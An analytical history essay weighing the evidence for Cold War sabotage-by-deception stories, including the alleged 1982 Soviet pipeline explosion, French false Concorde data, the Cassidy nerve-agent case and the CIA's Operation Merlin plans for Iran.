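A fire releases its energy much more slowly than a bomb. Natural gas explodes only where it has already mixed with air in the right proportion, and because it is lighter than air, it tends to rise and disperse. Most of the gas that escapes from a broken pipeline burns as a tall flame until it runs out. A large pipeline fire could therefore release three kilotons' worth of heat without producing anything like a three-kiloton blast. The infrared satellites in Reed's account detect heat, so they may have seen a big fire that somebody then compared to a bomb. The absence of an electromagnetic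 pulse is also consistent with a fire.

### The missing records

Rid examined Reed's claim in a 2012 article and a 2013 book, both called *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*. He found no press report from 1982 confirming the explosion, although Oleson quotes him as saying that accidents and pipeline explosions in the Soviet Union were regularly reported in the early 1980s. Rid concluded that the evidence was so thin that the episode "cannot be counted as a proven case of a successful logic bomb". Crawford adds that no such incident appears in declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage.

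The lack of press reports is only moderate evidence against the story. Soviet newspapers did not report every disaster, and at least one large pipeline fire in 1982 seems to have gone unreported in print until Reed's book appeared. The lack of official American records is stronger evidence, because Reed describes an alarm that went through NORAD, Air Force intelligence and the White House, each of which would normally have logged a possible missile launch or nuclear explosion. The White House tended to write little about the covert programme, but that would not explain a gap in NORAD's records, since the officers on watch knew nothing about the programme and thought they might be seeing an attack.

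The National Security Archive said that it had found no government document or other primary source on the explosion and had relied largely on Reed. It filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act and promised to report the results. When it later updated the post to accompany a collection of 98 documents on American cyber operations, it added nothing on the pipeline. A record may still exist, because agencies can take many years to answer such requests and can withhold what they find. But no version of the story cites a satellite image, a NORAD log or a seismic reading, although a three-kiloton blast at ground level might well have registered on instruments outside the Soviet Union. Judging by Schneier's summary, *The Secret History of a Cold War Mastermind* (French, 2020) also leaves open whether there was an explosion and whether Weiss's campaign caused one.

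### The fire near Tobolsk

Vasily Pchelintsev headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region of western Siberia in 1982. Within weeks of the publication of Reed's book, he told The Moscow Times that the American account was rubbish. He thought Reed must be describing a pipeline fire about 50 kilometres from Tobolsk in April 1982, and he knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

According to Pchelintsev, a government commission found that the builders had broken two rules. They had not put a bend in the pipe to let it expand and contract with the temperature, and they had not weighted it down where it crossed a marsh. On a warm April day the pipe rose out of the thawing ground and expanded in the heat. When it cooled that night it shrank and snapped, and a spark lit the gas. The flame shot sideways and set fire to a second pipeline twelve metres away. Pilots saw the blaze and reported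 it to the airport at Tyumen, which told the KGB.

Much of this makes physical sense. A metre of gas pipe 1.4 metres across displaces about 1.6 tonnes of water but weighs well under a tonne, even full of gas, so it will float in waterlogged ground unless something holds it down. The cold is only a partial explanation. Cooling by 20 degrees puts a stress of about 50 megapascals on steel that cannot contract, roughly a tenth of what the steel in a large gas pipeline can bear, so the pipe probably also had a bad weld or had bent severely as it rose.

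The two damaged lines carried gas from Urengoi to the industrial city of Chelyabinsk and did not supply Western Europe. Pchelintsev said that Chelyabinsk was without gas for a day and that workers rebuilt the damaged sections in that time. That would have been remarkably fast for two burnt pipelines in a thawing marsh, so he may have understated the accident.

Pchelintsev had reason to deny sabotage. If Reed was right, the KGB had stolen the software that destroyed the pipeline, and Pchelintsev's office had failed to protect an important installation or discover the cause. He was also speaking 22 years after the event, and The Moscow Times gave the commission's findings only as he reported them. The newspaper asked Gazpromavtomatika, a company that installs pipeline software, but the company had no information about explosions in 1982 and no employees left from that time. Crawford's review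 overstates Pchelintsev's authority by calling him the former head of the KGB, when he had run one regional office.

Yet his account has two strengths that Reed's lacks. He gives the place, the month, the cause and the city that lost its gas, all of which a researcher could check in Russian archives or with people who lived there. He also blames Soviet builders for serious carelessness, which an official who only wanted to protect the country's reputation might have left out.

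The April date would rule out the software as the cause. Even on Reed's earlier dating, at most four months passed between Weiss's meeting with Casey and the fire, and the software had to run normally for four or five months before it did anything. The sabotage story would therefore require either a second explosion later in 1982, which the region's KGB chief did not know about or concealed, or an explosion outside the Tyumen region, at a site that no published account has identified.

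The Tobolsk fire may also explain the alarm in Washington. Pilots could see it from a distance, and an infrared satellite would probably have detected it too. Unexpected heat in an empty part of Siberia could have briefly worried NORAD. If Weiss then told his colleagues not to worry, he may simply have known that it was a pipeline fire. Reed could have misremembered April as summer after more than twenty years. Nobody has shown that this happened, but this explanation requires fewer undocumented events than Reed's.

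### A train from another disaster

Oleson cites an article by the journalist Vidisha Joshi in which an anonymous source denies that the CIA was involved. In that account, a Russian engineer noticed a leak and kept raising the pressure to maintain the flow of gas. The escaping gas formed a cloud, which a passing train ignited.

This closely resembles the disaster near Ufa, in the Urals, on 4 June 1989. A damaged pipeline carrying natural-gas liquids leaked beside a railway. The operators saw the pressure falling and pumped harder instead of looking for the leak. The vapour, which is heavier than air, collected in low ground near the track and exploded as two passenger trains went by, killing 575 people.

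The train in Joshi's version almost certainly comes from Ufa. Joshi's version and the Ufa disaster both involve a leak, an attempt to restore the pressure and a train that ignites the gas cloud, while neither Reed nor Pchelintsev mentions a railway. The events are easy to confuse because the Ufa explosion happened on the line toward Chelyabinsk, the city that lost its gas after the Tobolsk fire. A reader who commented on Schneier's post about Weiss remembered the explosion between Chelyabinsk and Ufa but dated it to 1987 or 1988. The Ufa disaster is good evidence that a Soviet gas leak could cause an enormous explosion without sabotage. It cannot be the explosion Reed had in mind, because it killed hundreds of people and happened seven years too late, after he had left the White House.

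### What could still be true

The CIA may have altered pipeline software. The Soviets wanted control systems, the administration wanted to hinder the pipeline, and the CIA had a programme for passing on doctored goods. Allen's remark about bad oil-drilling technology suggests that officials were thinking about the energy industry, although he left office too early to have followed a shipment. However, Reed got the explanation from Weiss, who did not include it in his own article, and no account names the Canadian company. Even if the CIA or its Canadian partners did alter some code, Soviet engineers are unlikely to have used it to run a pipeline for months in 1982.

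If Pchelintsev is right about Tobolsk, a pipeline was disrupted in 1982, but the evidence points to bad construction. Weiss's flawed turbines are a better candidate for successful sabotage than the software because the timing fits. Workers began installing compressors on the export line in the summer of 1983, when the CIA had already had more than a year to prepare goods. The sanctions had also pushed the Soviets to build their own turbines, so their engineers would have been eager for Western designs, and a flawed drawing is much easier to smuggle than a turbine weighing many tonnes. A bad turbine would have stopped a compressor and reduced the flow of gas, rather than causing an explosion. But Weiss says only that the turbines were installed, without saying which pipeline they were on or whether they failed.

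The giant explosion is very unlikely to have happened. It is practically impossible on the export pipeline, which had neither gas nor working compressors at the time. An explosion on another Soviet pipeline would require a second great fire in 1982, software altered and installed within a few months, and an alarm that left no public trace in American records. A NORAD log from the summer or autumn of 1982, or a Soviet accident report from a different site, would be a reason to reconsider.

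## Did France pass false Concorde data to Soviet spies?

One popular explanation for the failure of the Tupolev Tu-144, a Soviet supersonic airliner, is that France let Soviet spies steal false data about its rival, Concorde. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde together in 1962. The Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, about two months before Concorde. The two aircraft looked so alike that Western newspapers called the Soviet one Konkordski. Concorde carried passengers until 2003, while the Tu-144, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Concorde Flying Supersonic*, made only 55 passenger flights.

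If France did pass false Concorde data to Soviet spies, it was planting flaws well before Weiss took his plan to Casey. The Soviet thefts are well documented, but the evidence for false data is much weaker and consists mostly of stories that are hard to trace to their original source.

### What Soviet spies took

Sergei Pavlov ran the Paris office of Aeroflot, the Soviet airline. *The Cold War Race to Build the Concorde* (Klein, 2016) reports that Pavlov recruited French Communists and paid informants to get inside the Toulouse factory where Concorde was being built. British and American intelligence warned the DST to watch him. On 1 February 1965 a DST officer sat opposite him in a restaurant for two hours, and the French arrested him as he tried to leave. He was carrying drawings of Concorde's landing gear and brakes. France expelled him, and he became deputy minister for civil aviation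 in Moscow.

Other collectors continued without him. According to a declassified CIA report that Klein cites, two Czechoslovak priests helped smuggle microfilm of Concorde's plans in toothpaste tubes, which spies posing as tourists carried on the Ostend–Warsaw Express. They may not have been real priests, since in 1967 a French court jailed two Czechoslovak agents who had been caught dressed as priests. Serge Fabiew had worked with the GRU since 1962. In decoded messages, Moscow congratulated him on getting the complete plans of Concorde. French officers did not arrest him until March 1977, at Orly airport, and a court sentenced him to twenty years.

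The largest known haul came from Britain. The KGB recruited an aeronautical engineer, code-named Ace, in 1967, according to Slashdot's *How the Concorde Plans Were Secretly Given To the Russians*. He allegedly handed over some 90,000 pages on new aircraft, including Concorde, the British Super VC-10 and the American Lockheed L-1011. Farber (2023), in *Professor Unmasks Russian Spy Who Stole the Secrets of Concorde*, adds that the papers included designs for Concorde's Olympus 593 engines. For a 2023 Channel 4 documentary, Calder Walton, an intelligence specialist at Harvard, used Mitrokhin's KGB papers to identify Ace as Ivor James Gregory, an engineer at British European Airways.

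Klein had earlier said that Ace worked in the British Aircraft Corporation's factory. A job at the airline fits the list of aircraft better, because an airline engineer could have seen papers from several manufacturers, including an American one. But he would normally have handled specifications and maintenance manuals more often than designers' calculations, so Tupolev may have learned less from the 90,000 pages than we would expect from so many.

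The evidence in another British case is weaker. James Doyle, an electronics engineer who had worked at the British Aircraft Corporation, claimed in 1971 that he had sold Concorde secrets to the Soviets. The authorities never prosecuted him, and the BBC's *The Concorde spy who sold secrets to Russia* says it remains unclear whether he passed on anything.

Some of these thefts came too late to shape the first Tu-144. Pavlov and Fabiew were active while Tupolev was designing it, but Ace began spying only a year or two before it flew, and Farber dates Ace's deliveries to the 1970s. Ace's papers could at most have influenced the redesigned Tu-144 that Tupolev brought to Paris in 1973. Blink Films, however, says in its description of its 2023 documentary *Concorde* that Russia smuggled out the blueprints and changed aviation forever.

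### Who says the data were false?

In October 1981 a former spy suggested on the BBC programme *Newsnight* that the Soviets might have received incorrect information about Concorde, and that this might have contributed to the Tu-144's 1973 crash in Paris. A later summary of the programme doesn't include his name or the intelligence service he worked for. His claim is hard to assess without those details, because a French or British officer could have known about a deception first-hand, while a Soviet officer would have known only if Moscow had discovered it. The summary also doesn't identify any falsified part that someone could look for in the aircraft.

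The Concorde story had appeared by October 1981, when Weiss had not yet made his proposal and Vetrov's spying was still secret, so it cannot have come from publicity about the American operation.

The most specific version is about tyres. It comes from *Konkordski*, a documentary that Channel 4 showed in August 1996 and NOVA showed in the United States in 1998 as *Supersonic Spies*. According to a contributor who summarised the transcript in *BBC TU144 / Konkordski article*, a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, Moscow sent Pavlov to collect scrapings of rubber that a Concorde test aircraft had left on a runway, and somebody gave him "something like bubble gum" instead. The contributor does not say who told this story on the programme or who made the false rubber.

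Concorde's tyres would have been worth stealing. The wings gave almost no lift until the pilot raised the nose for take-off, so the tyres had to carry nearly the whole weight of the aircraft at well over 200 miles an hour. Drawings in Pavlov's possession showed that he was interested in that part of the aircraft. But France expelled him in 1965, and Concorde did not fly until 2 March 1969, so no Concorde test aircraft could have left rubber on a runway while he was in Paris.

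The story could still have some truth in it. The French might have been testing tyres on another aircraft, or they might have tricked a different spy after 1965, whom someone later confused with Pavlov. Even so, the false rubber probably did little more than waste some Soviet laboratory time. A chemist can learn from scrapings what went into the rubber, but very little about the layers of cord that hold a tyre together. Soviet tyre makers would also have tested a new tyre on the ground before using it on an airliner, and something like bubble gum would have failed at once.

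Later versions of the story make stronger claims with less detail. Another contributor to the PPRuNe discussion repeats a rumour that Western officials supplied flawed plans that ruined the Tu-144, and some writers state as fact that both the British and French governments fed disinformation through spies they had detected. They name no official, document or false measurement. Klein quoted from the 1996 documentary and described the spying in detail, but did not mention false data. None of these accounts describes a false figure, material or shape found in a Tu-144.

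### Did the French have a chance to do it?

The DST's best opportunity to pass false data was with Pavlov. It knew who he was and might have turned one of his informants or slipped him false papers through one. Tupolev was still designing the Tu-144 then, so a false drawing might have had some effect.

Pavlov's arrest is evidence against this. If the DST had planted the papers he was carrying, it would have wanted them to reach Moscow, and the arrest prevented that. The DST might have given him other false papers earlier, but arresting him would have warned Moscow to recheck everything he had sent.

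Fabiew was a much worse channel for false data. He seems to have worked for years before the French discovered him, and they could not have deliberately passed false papers to a spy they did not know about. They could have put errors into the factory's own files for a spy to steal, but Concorde's builders might then have used the false figures too. Moscow's congratulations show only that the GRU was pleased with the plans, and convincing fakes would have pleased it too.

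Having several sources also gave the Soviets some protection. If Pavlov had sent a false drawing of the landing gear, engineers could have compared it with Fabiew's supposedly complete plans. To deceive them for long, France would have had to control both men or keep the true drawing from Fabiew's network.

### How much did Tupolev copy?

False data could have done little damage if Tupolev's engineers took little from Concorde. Hackaday's *Cold War Spying and the Questionable Use of Smuggled Blueprints* (2023) questions the evidence that the Tu-144 was just a Concorde clone. The resemblance between the two aircraft is weak evidence alone, because an aircraft meant to fly at twice the speed of sound needs thin wings and a slender body. Britain's Bristol and France's Sud Aviation had separately designed supersonic airliners that looked much alike before the two countries joined forces.

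John Farley, a British test pilot who was shown around a Tu-144 by one of its pilots in 1972, argued in the PPRuNe discussion that it was not a copy of Concorde. The Soviet aircraft was bigger, he wrote, with a different engine layout and a double-delta wing. The front edge of a double-delta wing has two main sections at different angles, while Concorde's curved continuously. Farley accepted that there had been spying, but thought each side mainly wanted to know the other's strengths and weaknesses in order to win sales. He was well placed to judge the aircraft, but not to know what Soviet intelligence had asked for.

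The Tu-144's first engine, the Kuznetsov NK-144, was also a different type from Concorde's Olympus. It was a turbofan, which sends some of its air around the hot core, while the Olympus was a turbojet, which sends all of it through. The NK-144 first ran in July 1964, three years before the KGB recruited Ace, so his Olympus papers cannot explain its design. It burned so much fuel because the Tu-144 had to keep its afterburners on, spraying extra fuel into the exhaust, to stay supersonic. Concorde could cruise without them. Tupolev later replaced the NK-144 with a turbojet. Soviet engineers might have learned something from Ace by then, but they also had good reasons to look for a more economical engine.

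The redesign before 1973 is the best place to look for copying. The New World's *The Rise and Fall of Concordski* describes a more curved wing, a longer fuselage and engines placed farther from the centre, like Concorde's. One of the most successful changes was Tupolev's own, the addition of canards, small retractable wings behind the cockpit that Concorde did not have. They lifted the nose at low speed, so the pilot could lower the control surfaces on the main wing and gain lift there as well. Farley was amazed at how much more slowly the new version could land. The redesign may have used stolen information where it followed Concorde, but there is no sign that this information was false.

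### Why a bad aircraft proves little

Tupolev's aircraft could have turned out badly for several reasons that would look much the same from outside. One contributor on PPRuNe said its engine air intakes were a weak point and argued that a real copy would have got them right. But Tupolev could have got them wrong by working from a false drawing, by working from a true drawing without the instructions for controlling the moving parts, or by following a complete design with poor workmanship. He could also have ignored the stolen papers and designed a worse intake himself.

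The landing gear is similarly ambiguous evidence. The first Tu-144 had 24 main wheels and the production version had 16, while Concorde had eight. Tupolev could have chosen more wheels to spread the weight on weaker Soviet runways, a choice he could have made without stolen or planted data. Someone who believes the bubble-gum story might instead take the extra wheels as a sign that the Soviets never learned to make a strong enough tyre.

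The Tu-144's failure is weak evidence of French deception, because most of it can be explained without it. The aircraft's engines burned a lot of fuel and its schedule was tight, and even Concorde, a much better aircraft, never earned back what it cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a rushed Soviet supersonic airliner had an 80 per cent chance of failing without French deception and a 95 per cent chance with it. The failure would then multiply the odds of deception by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Someone who had thought deception 20 per cent likely would raise that to about 23 per cent.

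A French record of the exact false figure, with a date, would be far more useful, especially if the same figure appeared in a Tupolev drawing. Researchers would also have to check whether Soviet engineers could reasonably have chosen the same figure themselves. A French record alone would show that France tried to deceive the Soviets, but not that Tupolev used what it sent.

### The crash in Paris

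On 3 June 1973 a Tu-144 climbed steeply during its display at the Paris Air Show, levelled off violently, dived and broke up as the pilot tried to pull out. The crash killed all six crew members and eight people on the ground. The former spy on *Newsnight* linked it to false Concorde data. According to the documentary that carried the tyre story, however, the pilot pushed the nose down to avoid a French Mirage fighter that was secretly photographing the canards, lost engine power, dived to restart the engines and overstressed the aircraft in pulling out.

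Other explanations include reckless showmanship, a crew member with a camera who fell against the controls, and a last-minute change to the flight-control system. The official inquiry did not determine the cause, though it ruled out inadequate structural design. Both governments had reasons to clear the aircraft, since Moscow wanted to protect its reputation and France wanted permission to fly Concorde over Soviet territory.

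An investigator could blame false data only by showing that a particular false figure reached Tupolev, that his engineers used it in a particular part, and that this part started the accident or failed under a load it should have survived. None of the published versions names the part. The wing did break, but designers normally make an airliner strong enough to bear about 2.5 times its own weight, plus a 50% safety margin, and a sharp pull-out near the ground could exceed that even in a well-designed aircraft. Other Tu-144s kept flying, and NASA used a modified one for supersonic research in the 1990s, which it would be unlikely to have done if stolen figures had left all Tu-144s with dangerously weak wings.

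## Did the Soviets notice, and do planted flaws work?

The Americans who described the CIA's operation disagree about whether the Soviets ever discovered it. Weiss wrote that they never did. Reed, in a passage that Oleson quotes, says the Soviets eventually realized they had stolen bogus technology and then could not tell which equipment was sound. Both men present the operation as a success, but of different kinds. A flaw does most damage while nobody suspects it, but the general distrust Reed describes can begin only once someone suspects a flaw.

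### What Moscow could have known

Weiss probably meant only that the Soviets did not uncover the operation by themselves while it was running. Soviet diplomats in Washington could have read about the deception programme in *Aviation Week*, which described it in March 1986, as Weiss mentions in the same passage. The KGB also had good reason for suspicion once it learned of Vetrov's treason, by April 1983, because it then knew that the West had seen its collectors' list. After losing Vetrov, the CIA would have had trouble confirming even that the Soviets had not uncovered the operation themselves. Soviet silence would prove little, since a KGB that had supplied sabotaged goods would have wanted to hide it.

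Oleson gives the most detail on Soviet suspicions. He writes that the Soviet minister for science and technology concluded that somebody had sabotaged the technology, and that the defence minister wondered whether the KGB had supplied bad equipment to troops in Afghanistan. He also reports that Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow inside the CIA, passed on hints of an American operation. Moscow then asked Robert Hanssen, its spy in the FBI, for more information, and he identified Weiss.

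All of this comes from a YouTube documentary that seems unreliable. Oleson cites the same film for the claim that France had a pro-Moscow premier named Picard in January 1983, but the prime minister then was Pierre Mauroy. Ames's and Hanssen's hints to the KGB also came too late to expose the operation in its first three years. Ames began working for the KGB in April 1985. Hanssen had sold secrets to the GRU some years earlier, but he did not approach the KGB until October 1985. The KGB had caught Vetrov long before then, and Western governments had expelled many KGB officers. The two men could still have helped Moscow reassess what it had stolen.

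KGB veteran Mikhail Leontyev told The Moscow Times that the service thoroughly checked its secret purchases, but he did not say that the checks had ever found a doctored item. Checks on arrival would catch a dead chip or a drawing with an obvious mistake, but the chips Reed described were supposed to pass them and fail later, so Leontyev's account also leaves open whether the Soviets noticed the planted flaws.

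Soviet users could also have noticed the failures without suspecting sabotage. According to Leebaert, whom Oleson cites, officials blamed the manager when a factory broke down, and the KGB answered complaints about bad technology by saying it was the best the West had. An engineer with a faulty chip would have had little hope of persuading anyone to consider sabotage.

The KGB probably became suspicious after it caught Vetrov, and some Soviet users may well have complained about bad goods. But there is no good public evidence that anyone in the Soviet Union identified a particular planted flaw.

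### Could the plan lose?

Weiss argued that the plan would "succeed even if compromised", because if a double agent told the KGB about the operation, the suspicious Soviets would probably question and reject everything Line X had collected. French, whom Oleson quotes, describes a milder result, in which the KGB's customers would have to test and retest each unit, causing delays and quarrels.

Thieves who suspect planted flaws can lose much less by testing everything than by rejecting everything. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound stolen item saves Soviet engineers ten months of work, while a flawed one sets them back forty. If 5 per cent of the items are flawed, engineers who use everything untested still save an average of 7.5 months per item. At 20 per cent the average saving falls to zero, and beyond that they would do better to throw everything away, as Weiss hoped. But if one month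 of testing per item finds every flaw, they still save an average of seven months per item when 20 per cent are flawed. At that rate, stealing would stop being worthwhile only if testing took eight months or more per item.

Weiss's argument therefore holds only if the thief cannot easily tell good items from bad. It applies well to chips with delayed faults, because a short test would miss the fault and a long one would use up much of the time the theft had saved. It applies less well to documents, because an engineer could often check a suspicious figure against a published one or the GRU's copy.

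The thief also has to believe that flaws are common. Soviet collectors brought home 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware a year, so if the CIA had doctored 100 of them, less than 2 per cent would have been flawed. At that rate the engineers in the illustration would still save about nine months per item without testing anything. They would reject everything only if they greatly overestimated the number of flaws. A rumour of sabotage might then work nearly as well as real sabotage and cost far less. The officials who spoke to *Aviation Week* may have had this in mind, though there is no evidence that they did.

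The KGB could also have ruled out anything stolen before Weiss proposed the plan, since this operation could not have tampered with it. Reed suggests that every part of the Soviet system might have been infected, and Safire wrote that all the software the KGB had stolen "for years" became suspect, delaying thousands of technicians and scientists. Both claims depend on the KGB either failing to work out when the danger began or fearing that the Americans had planted flaws earlier. Neither man names a laboratory that stopped work or a Soviet order to reject Western goods.

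A thief who discovers a planted flaw also has a reason to improve his tests. A service that learns about delayed faults can test chips for longer, buy samples from several sellers, and keep stolen software away from important machinery until it has watched the program run. These precautions cost the thief money, which helps the saboteur, but they make the next flaw harder to plant. They also catch ordinary defects that the thief might otherwise have missed.

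Planted flaws can also hurt the technology's owner in a way that Weiss did not discuss. A flawed item has to be mostly genuine to be convincing, so a thief who finds the flaw can still use the rest.

### The expulsions

The damage from expelling Soviet officers is easier to measure. Casey sent his deputy to Europe to warn NATO governments and their intelligence services about Line X. By Weiss's count, allied governments then expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and the agents who supplied them, and Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. Oleson's figures give a similar total of about 197, since France expelled 47 officials and other countries expelled about 150 officers.

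Oleson adds another 200 officers whom the KGB withdrew, which brings the total to nearly 400. Directorate T had only about 300 officers abroad, so either some of the 400 did other work or the figures are too high. The order of magnitude is still credible, because governments carried out many of the expulsions publicly and some of the agents who worked with the officers ended up in court. No comparable record exists for the planted goods.

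The effects of the expulsions and the planted goods are hard to separate because the two came so close together. American shipments began in 1982 and the large French expulsion came in spring 1983, so either could explain a drop in the useful technology reaching a Soviet ministry in 1984. But they should have left different traces. If the expulsions did most of the harm, fewer items would have arrived, but the ministries would have kept asking for them and using what they got. If the planted flaws did most of it, the ministries would have rejected more of what arrived, tested it for longer and perhaps asked for less. Records from the VPK or the ministries could show which happened, but nobody has produced them.

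Weiss attributes the collapse of Line X to the expulsions. He says only that the programme of planting flawed goods had great success, and doesn't estimate how much it harmed the Soviets. He also quotes Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser, who wrote in 1994 that Soviet computing and microelectronics were 15 years behind the West. But Weiss also says the gap was already more than ten years in the détente period, before the CIA had planted anything, so little of the gap can be due to flawed chips.

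The expulsions also removed the people carrying the CIA's goods to Moscow, which would have been odd if the goods were causing enormous harm. Perhaps the Americans thought the operation had little time left once Vetrov had disappeared. According to Oleson, Weiss told the FBI's director at some point that the bureau could now act against Line X's sources, so he evidently expected the deception to end. The French had no obligation to protect an American operation and may have acted when it suited them.

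Weiss suggested that Farewell might deserve a footnote in the history of the end of the Cold War. He listed falling oil and gold prices, the American arms build-up and an already weak economy among the Soviet Union's troubles. According to French, the historian Anthony Cave Brown believed that Weiss's deceptions had cost Moscow untold billions and ultimately brought the Soviet Union down, but Weiss's more modest assessment has far better support.

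### False research on nerve agents

An earlier American deception may have helped the Soviets. In 1959 the FBI arranged for Joseph Cassidy, an army sergeant, to meet an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The officer recruited him, but Cassidy was working for the FBI and misled the GRU for about two decades. While he was posted to the Army's chemical weapons centre in Maryland in the 1960s, the FBI and the Army used him to pass the Soviets research on a nerve agent that American chemists had failed to turn into a usable weapon. They hoped Soviet chemists would waste years on it.

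According to Spotter Up's *Operation Shocker*, the journalist David Wise, who wrote about the case in *Cassidy's Run*, suggested that the misleading research may have backfired by encouraging the Soviet programme that produced the Novichok nerve agents. One of these agents poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018.

This could have happened in two ways. Soviet chemists might have started from the failed American work and solved the problem that had stopped it. A deceiver who claims success where his own scientists failed is betting that the other side's scientists will fail too. The false papers could also have persuaded Soviet leaders that the Americans were ahead, and so to give their own chemists more money, whether or not the chemistry in the papers was any good.

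The dates fit Wise's suggestion, since Soviet chemists began the Novichok work in the early 1970s, soon after Cassidy delivered the papers. But the Soviet Union had been making nerve agents for years and knew that the United States was too, so it had other reasons to look for new ones. The suggestion is plausible but unproven, and it would be much stronger if a Soviet document or chemist had connected the programme to the American papers.

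The GRU does not seem to have discovered the deception while it was still useful. The FBI collected photographs and other evidence against two Soviet agents in the case, Gilberto Lopez y Rivas and his wife Alicia Castellanos, but the Justice Department let them leave the country without prosecuting them. Lopez y Rivas admitted to espionage in a 1978 interview. By then the GRU could have guessed that the FBI had been watching Cassidy's deliveries, but Soviet chemists would have had the false research for about ten years.

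### Operation Merlin

In 2000 the CIA tried to give Iran flawed plans for part of a nuclear weapon, in an operation code-named Merlin. Merlin is much better documented than Farewell. James Risen, a New York Times reporter, described it in his 2006 book *State of War*, and the government later prosecuted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, for leaking it to him. A jury convicted Sterling in 2015, and the U.S. Court of Appeals (2017) overturned one conviction but upheld the others. The CIA's witnesses had an interest in defending the operation. The agency's internal cables, which prosecutors filed with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2015), are more useful because CIA officers wrote them before anything had leaked.

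The plans were for a firing set, the device that sends a precisely timed electrical pulse to the explosives around a weapon's nuclear core. A former Soviet designer helped scientists at an American national laboratory reproduce a Russian model, and by May 1997 they had a working version on a laboratory bench. By January 1998 they had added hidden electrical, material and design flaws. The flaws were nested, so correcting one might cause another problem, and a last flaw was supposed to stop the weapon from detonating even if everything else seemed to work.

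The CIA then had the flaws tested, a step missing from every account of the Farewell operation. It gave the plans and a partial list of components to a separate group of experts at the laboratory, who did not know about the sabotage, and asked them to build a working firing set. After three months of intense effort, they got a bench version to work. They had corrected some of the flaws but, despite more than 200 years of combined experience, never suspected that the flaws were deliberate. Wheeler's *Leak trial of CIA whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling* reports testimony that they found 25 per cent of the flaws. It gives the time as five months, probably counting from the end of the design work in late 1997 to the review in May 1998.

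This is the best available evidence on whether experts can find planted flaws, and it is mixed. Very good engineers did not detect the sabotage, which makes it more believable that Soviet engineers missed it too. But the engineers in this case still got a sabotaged device working in a few months, because they treated the flaws as ordinary engineering problems and fixed enough of them.

The result should have troubled the CIA more than it did. In May 1997 the CIA had planned to send the design to Iran only after the experts certified that it could not work or be made to work. When the experts made it work a year later, the CIA argued that a bench version would give the Iranians false confidence, and that the remaining flaws would appear when they tried to fit the device into a weapon. That may have been right, but the experts had not had time to test it. A better argument was the laboratory's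 view that the Russian design was at least twenty years too advanced for a beginner's weapon and would not have worked in one even without the flaws.

The CIA intended to send the flawed plans through a Russian engineer, known as Merlin, who had worked at a Soviet nuclear weapons centre. He was to pose as a greedy middleman and was not supposed to know about the flaws. According to Risen's account, reposted from the Guardian in *George Bush insists that Iran must not be allowed to develop nuclear* (Nakhai, 2015), Merlin saw the plans in a San Francisco hotel in 1998, identified a flaw within minutes and told the CIA officers, "This isn't right."

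The CIA's cable gives a less dramatic account of the meeting, in which Merlin spent about an hour on the technical details and asked why the package listed components that did not appear on the drawings. The laboratory explained that it had deliberately left them out so that the plans would seem to come from a designer who knew the parts were necessary but not how to make them. In testimony quoted on Wheeler's blog, emptywheel, Merlin said he had seen no flaws, only incomplete information, and that a real set of drawings would be a hundred times more complicated. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Response to the Defendant's Motion for Judgment of Acquittal* (2015) accepts that Merlin "raised initial concerns about the plans" and that Sterling and a senior officer then spoke privately.

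Merlin noticed a gap in the plans at the first meeting, but that gap was part of the cover story, and there is no good evidence that he found any of the hidden defects. An Iranian engineer might have noticed the same gap and either accepted the explanation or decided the whole package was suspicious. The laboratory had also written the parts list in English, and one of its own scientists admitted at the trial that he had never seen a Russian drawing with an English parts list. Such a slip could have exposed the plans before anyone examined the electronics.

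In February 2000 Merlin took the plans to Iran's mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Nobody answered the door, so he left the envelope in a mailbox and covered it with a newspaper, according to the Associated Press' *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial*. Risen wrote that Merlin had added a letter warning the Iranians about a flaw, and The Irish Times' *US agency accused of Iran gaffes on nuclear weapons* repeated the allegation. Merlin called it a lie. The journalist Walter Pincus, quoted in emptywheel's *Walter Pincus' Great Intelligence Work* (2015), also found that CIA memos and trial witnesses contradicted Risen. Merlin had never learned of the hidden flaws, so he could at most have warned that the plans were incomplete, which the CIA wanted him to say.

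The Iranians never replied. Risen reports that an Iranian official in Vienna changed his travel arrangements and flew home within days, so the plans may have reached Tehran, but no public evidence shows that anyone there studied or used them. Merlin testified that he and senior CIA officers considered the mission a success. Their standard was low. According to a December 1998 cable, the CIA would be satisfied if an Iranian official accepted the plans and sent them home for study. The CIA had also made the parts list distinctive enough that it might learn whether Iran was trying to build the design, but it has never reported any sign of this. Wheeler describes a March 2003 cable that proposed using Merlin to approach Iran again, so the CIA evidently did not think the first delivery had been enough.

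Critics worried that the plans could have helped Iran. AFP's *CIA gave Iran nuclear design in botched plot* (2006) reports Risen's claim that sophisticated Russian scientists could easily have corrected the errors. The laboratory test suggests that "easily" is too strong, but it supports the general worry. Iran already had other nuclear blueprints from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology. Risen pointed out that Iran's engineers could have compared the two sets. They might then have kept the sound parts of the American plans and ignored the rest, though there is no evidence that they did this either.

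Iran learned of the operation from Risen's book in 2006, if it did not know already. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the CIA had by then worked on the programme for about a decade, including two years in which scientists created and tested the flaws.

The disclosure could make international inspectors, as well as Iran, distrust the documents they received. Weiss had assumed that only the thief would lose confidence in them. emptywheel's *What Was the CIA Really Doing with Merlin by 2003?* (2015) quotes a Bloomberg report in which two diplomats said the IAEA would probably review the intelligence it had received about Iran, now that the trial had shown the CIA passing doctored blueprints. An inspector who finds weapon plans in Tehran has to know whether Iranians drew them or Americans planted them.

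### Altered parts for Iran and Libya

Oleson writes in a footnote that the CIA also infiltrated Khan's network around 2000 and put doctored parts among components it was selling to Iran and Libya. He takes this from Edward Betts, who published a monograph on Vetrov online, and does not say what the parts were, who found them or what they broke. Oleson is a weak source for this case, but the method makes sense.

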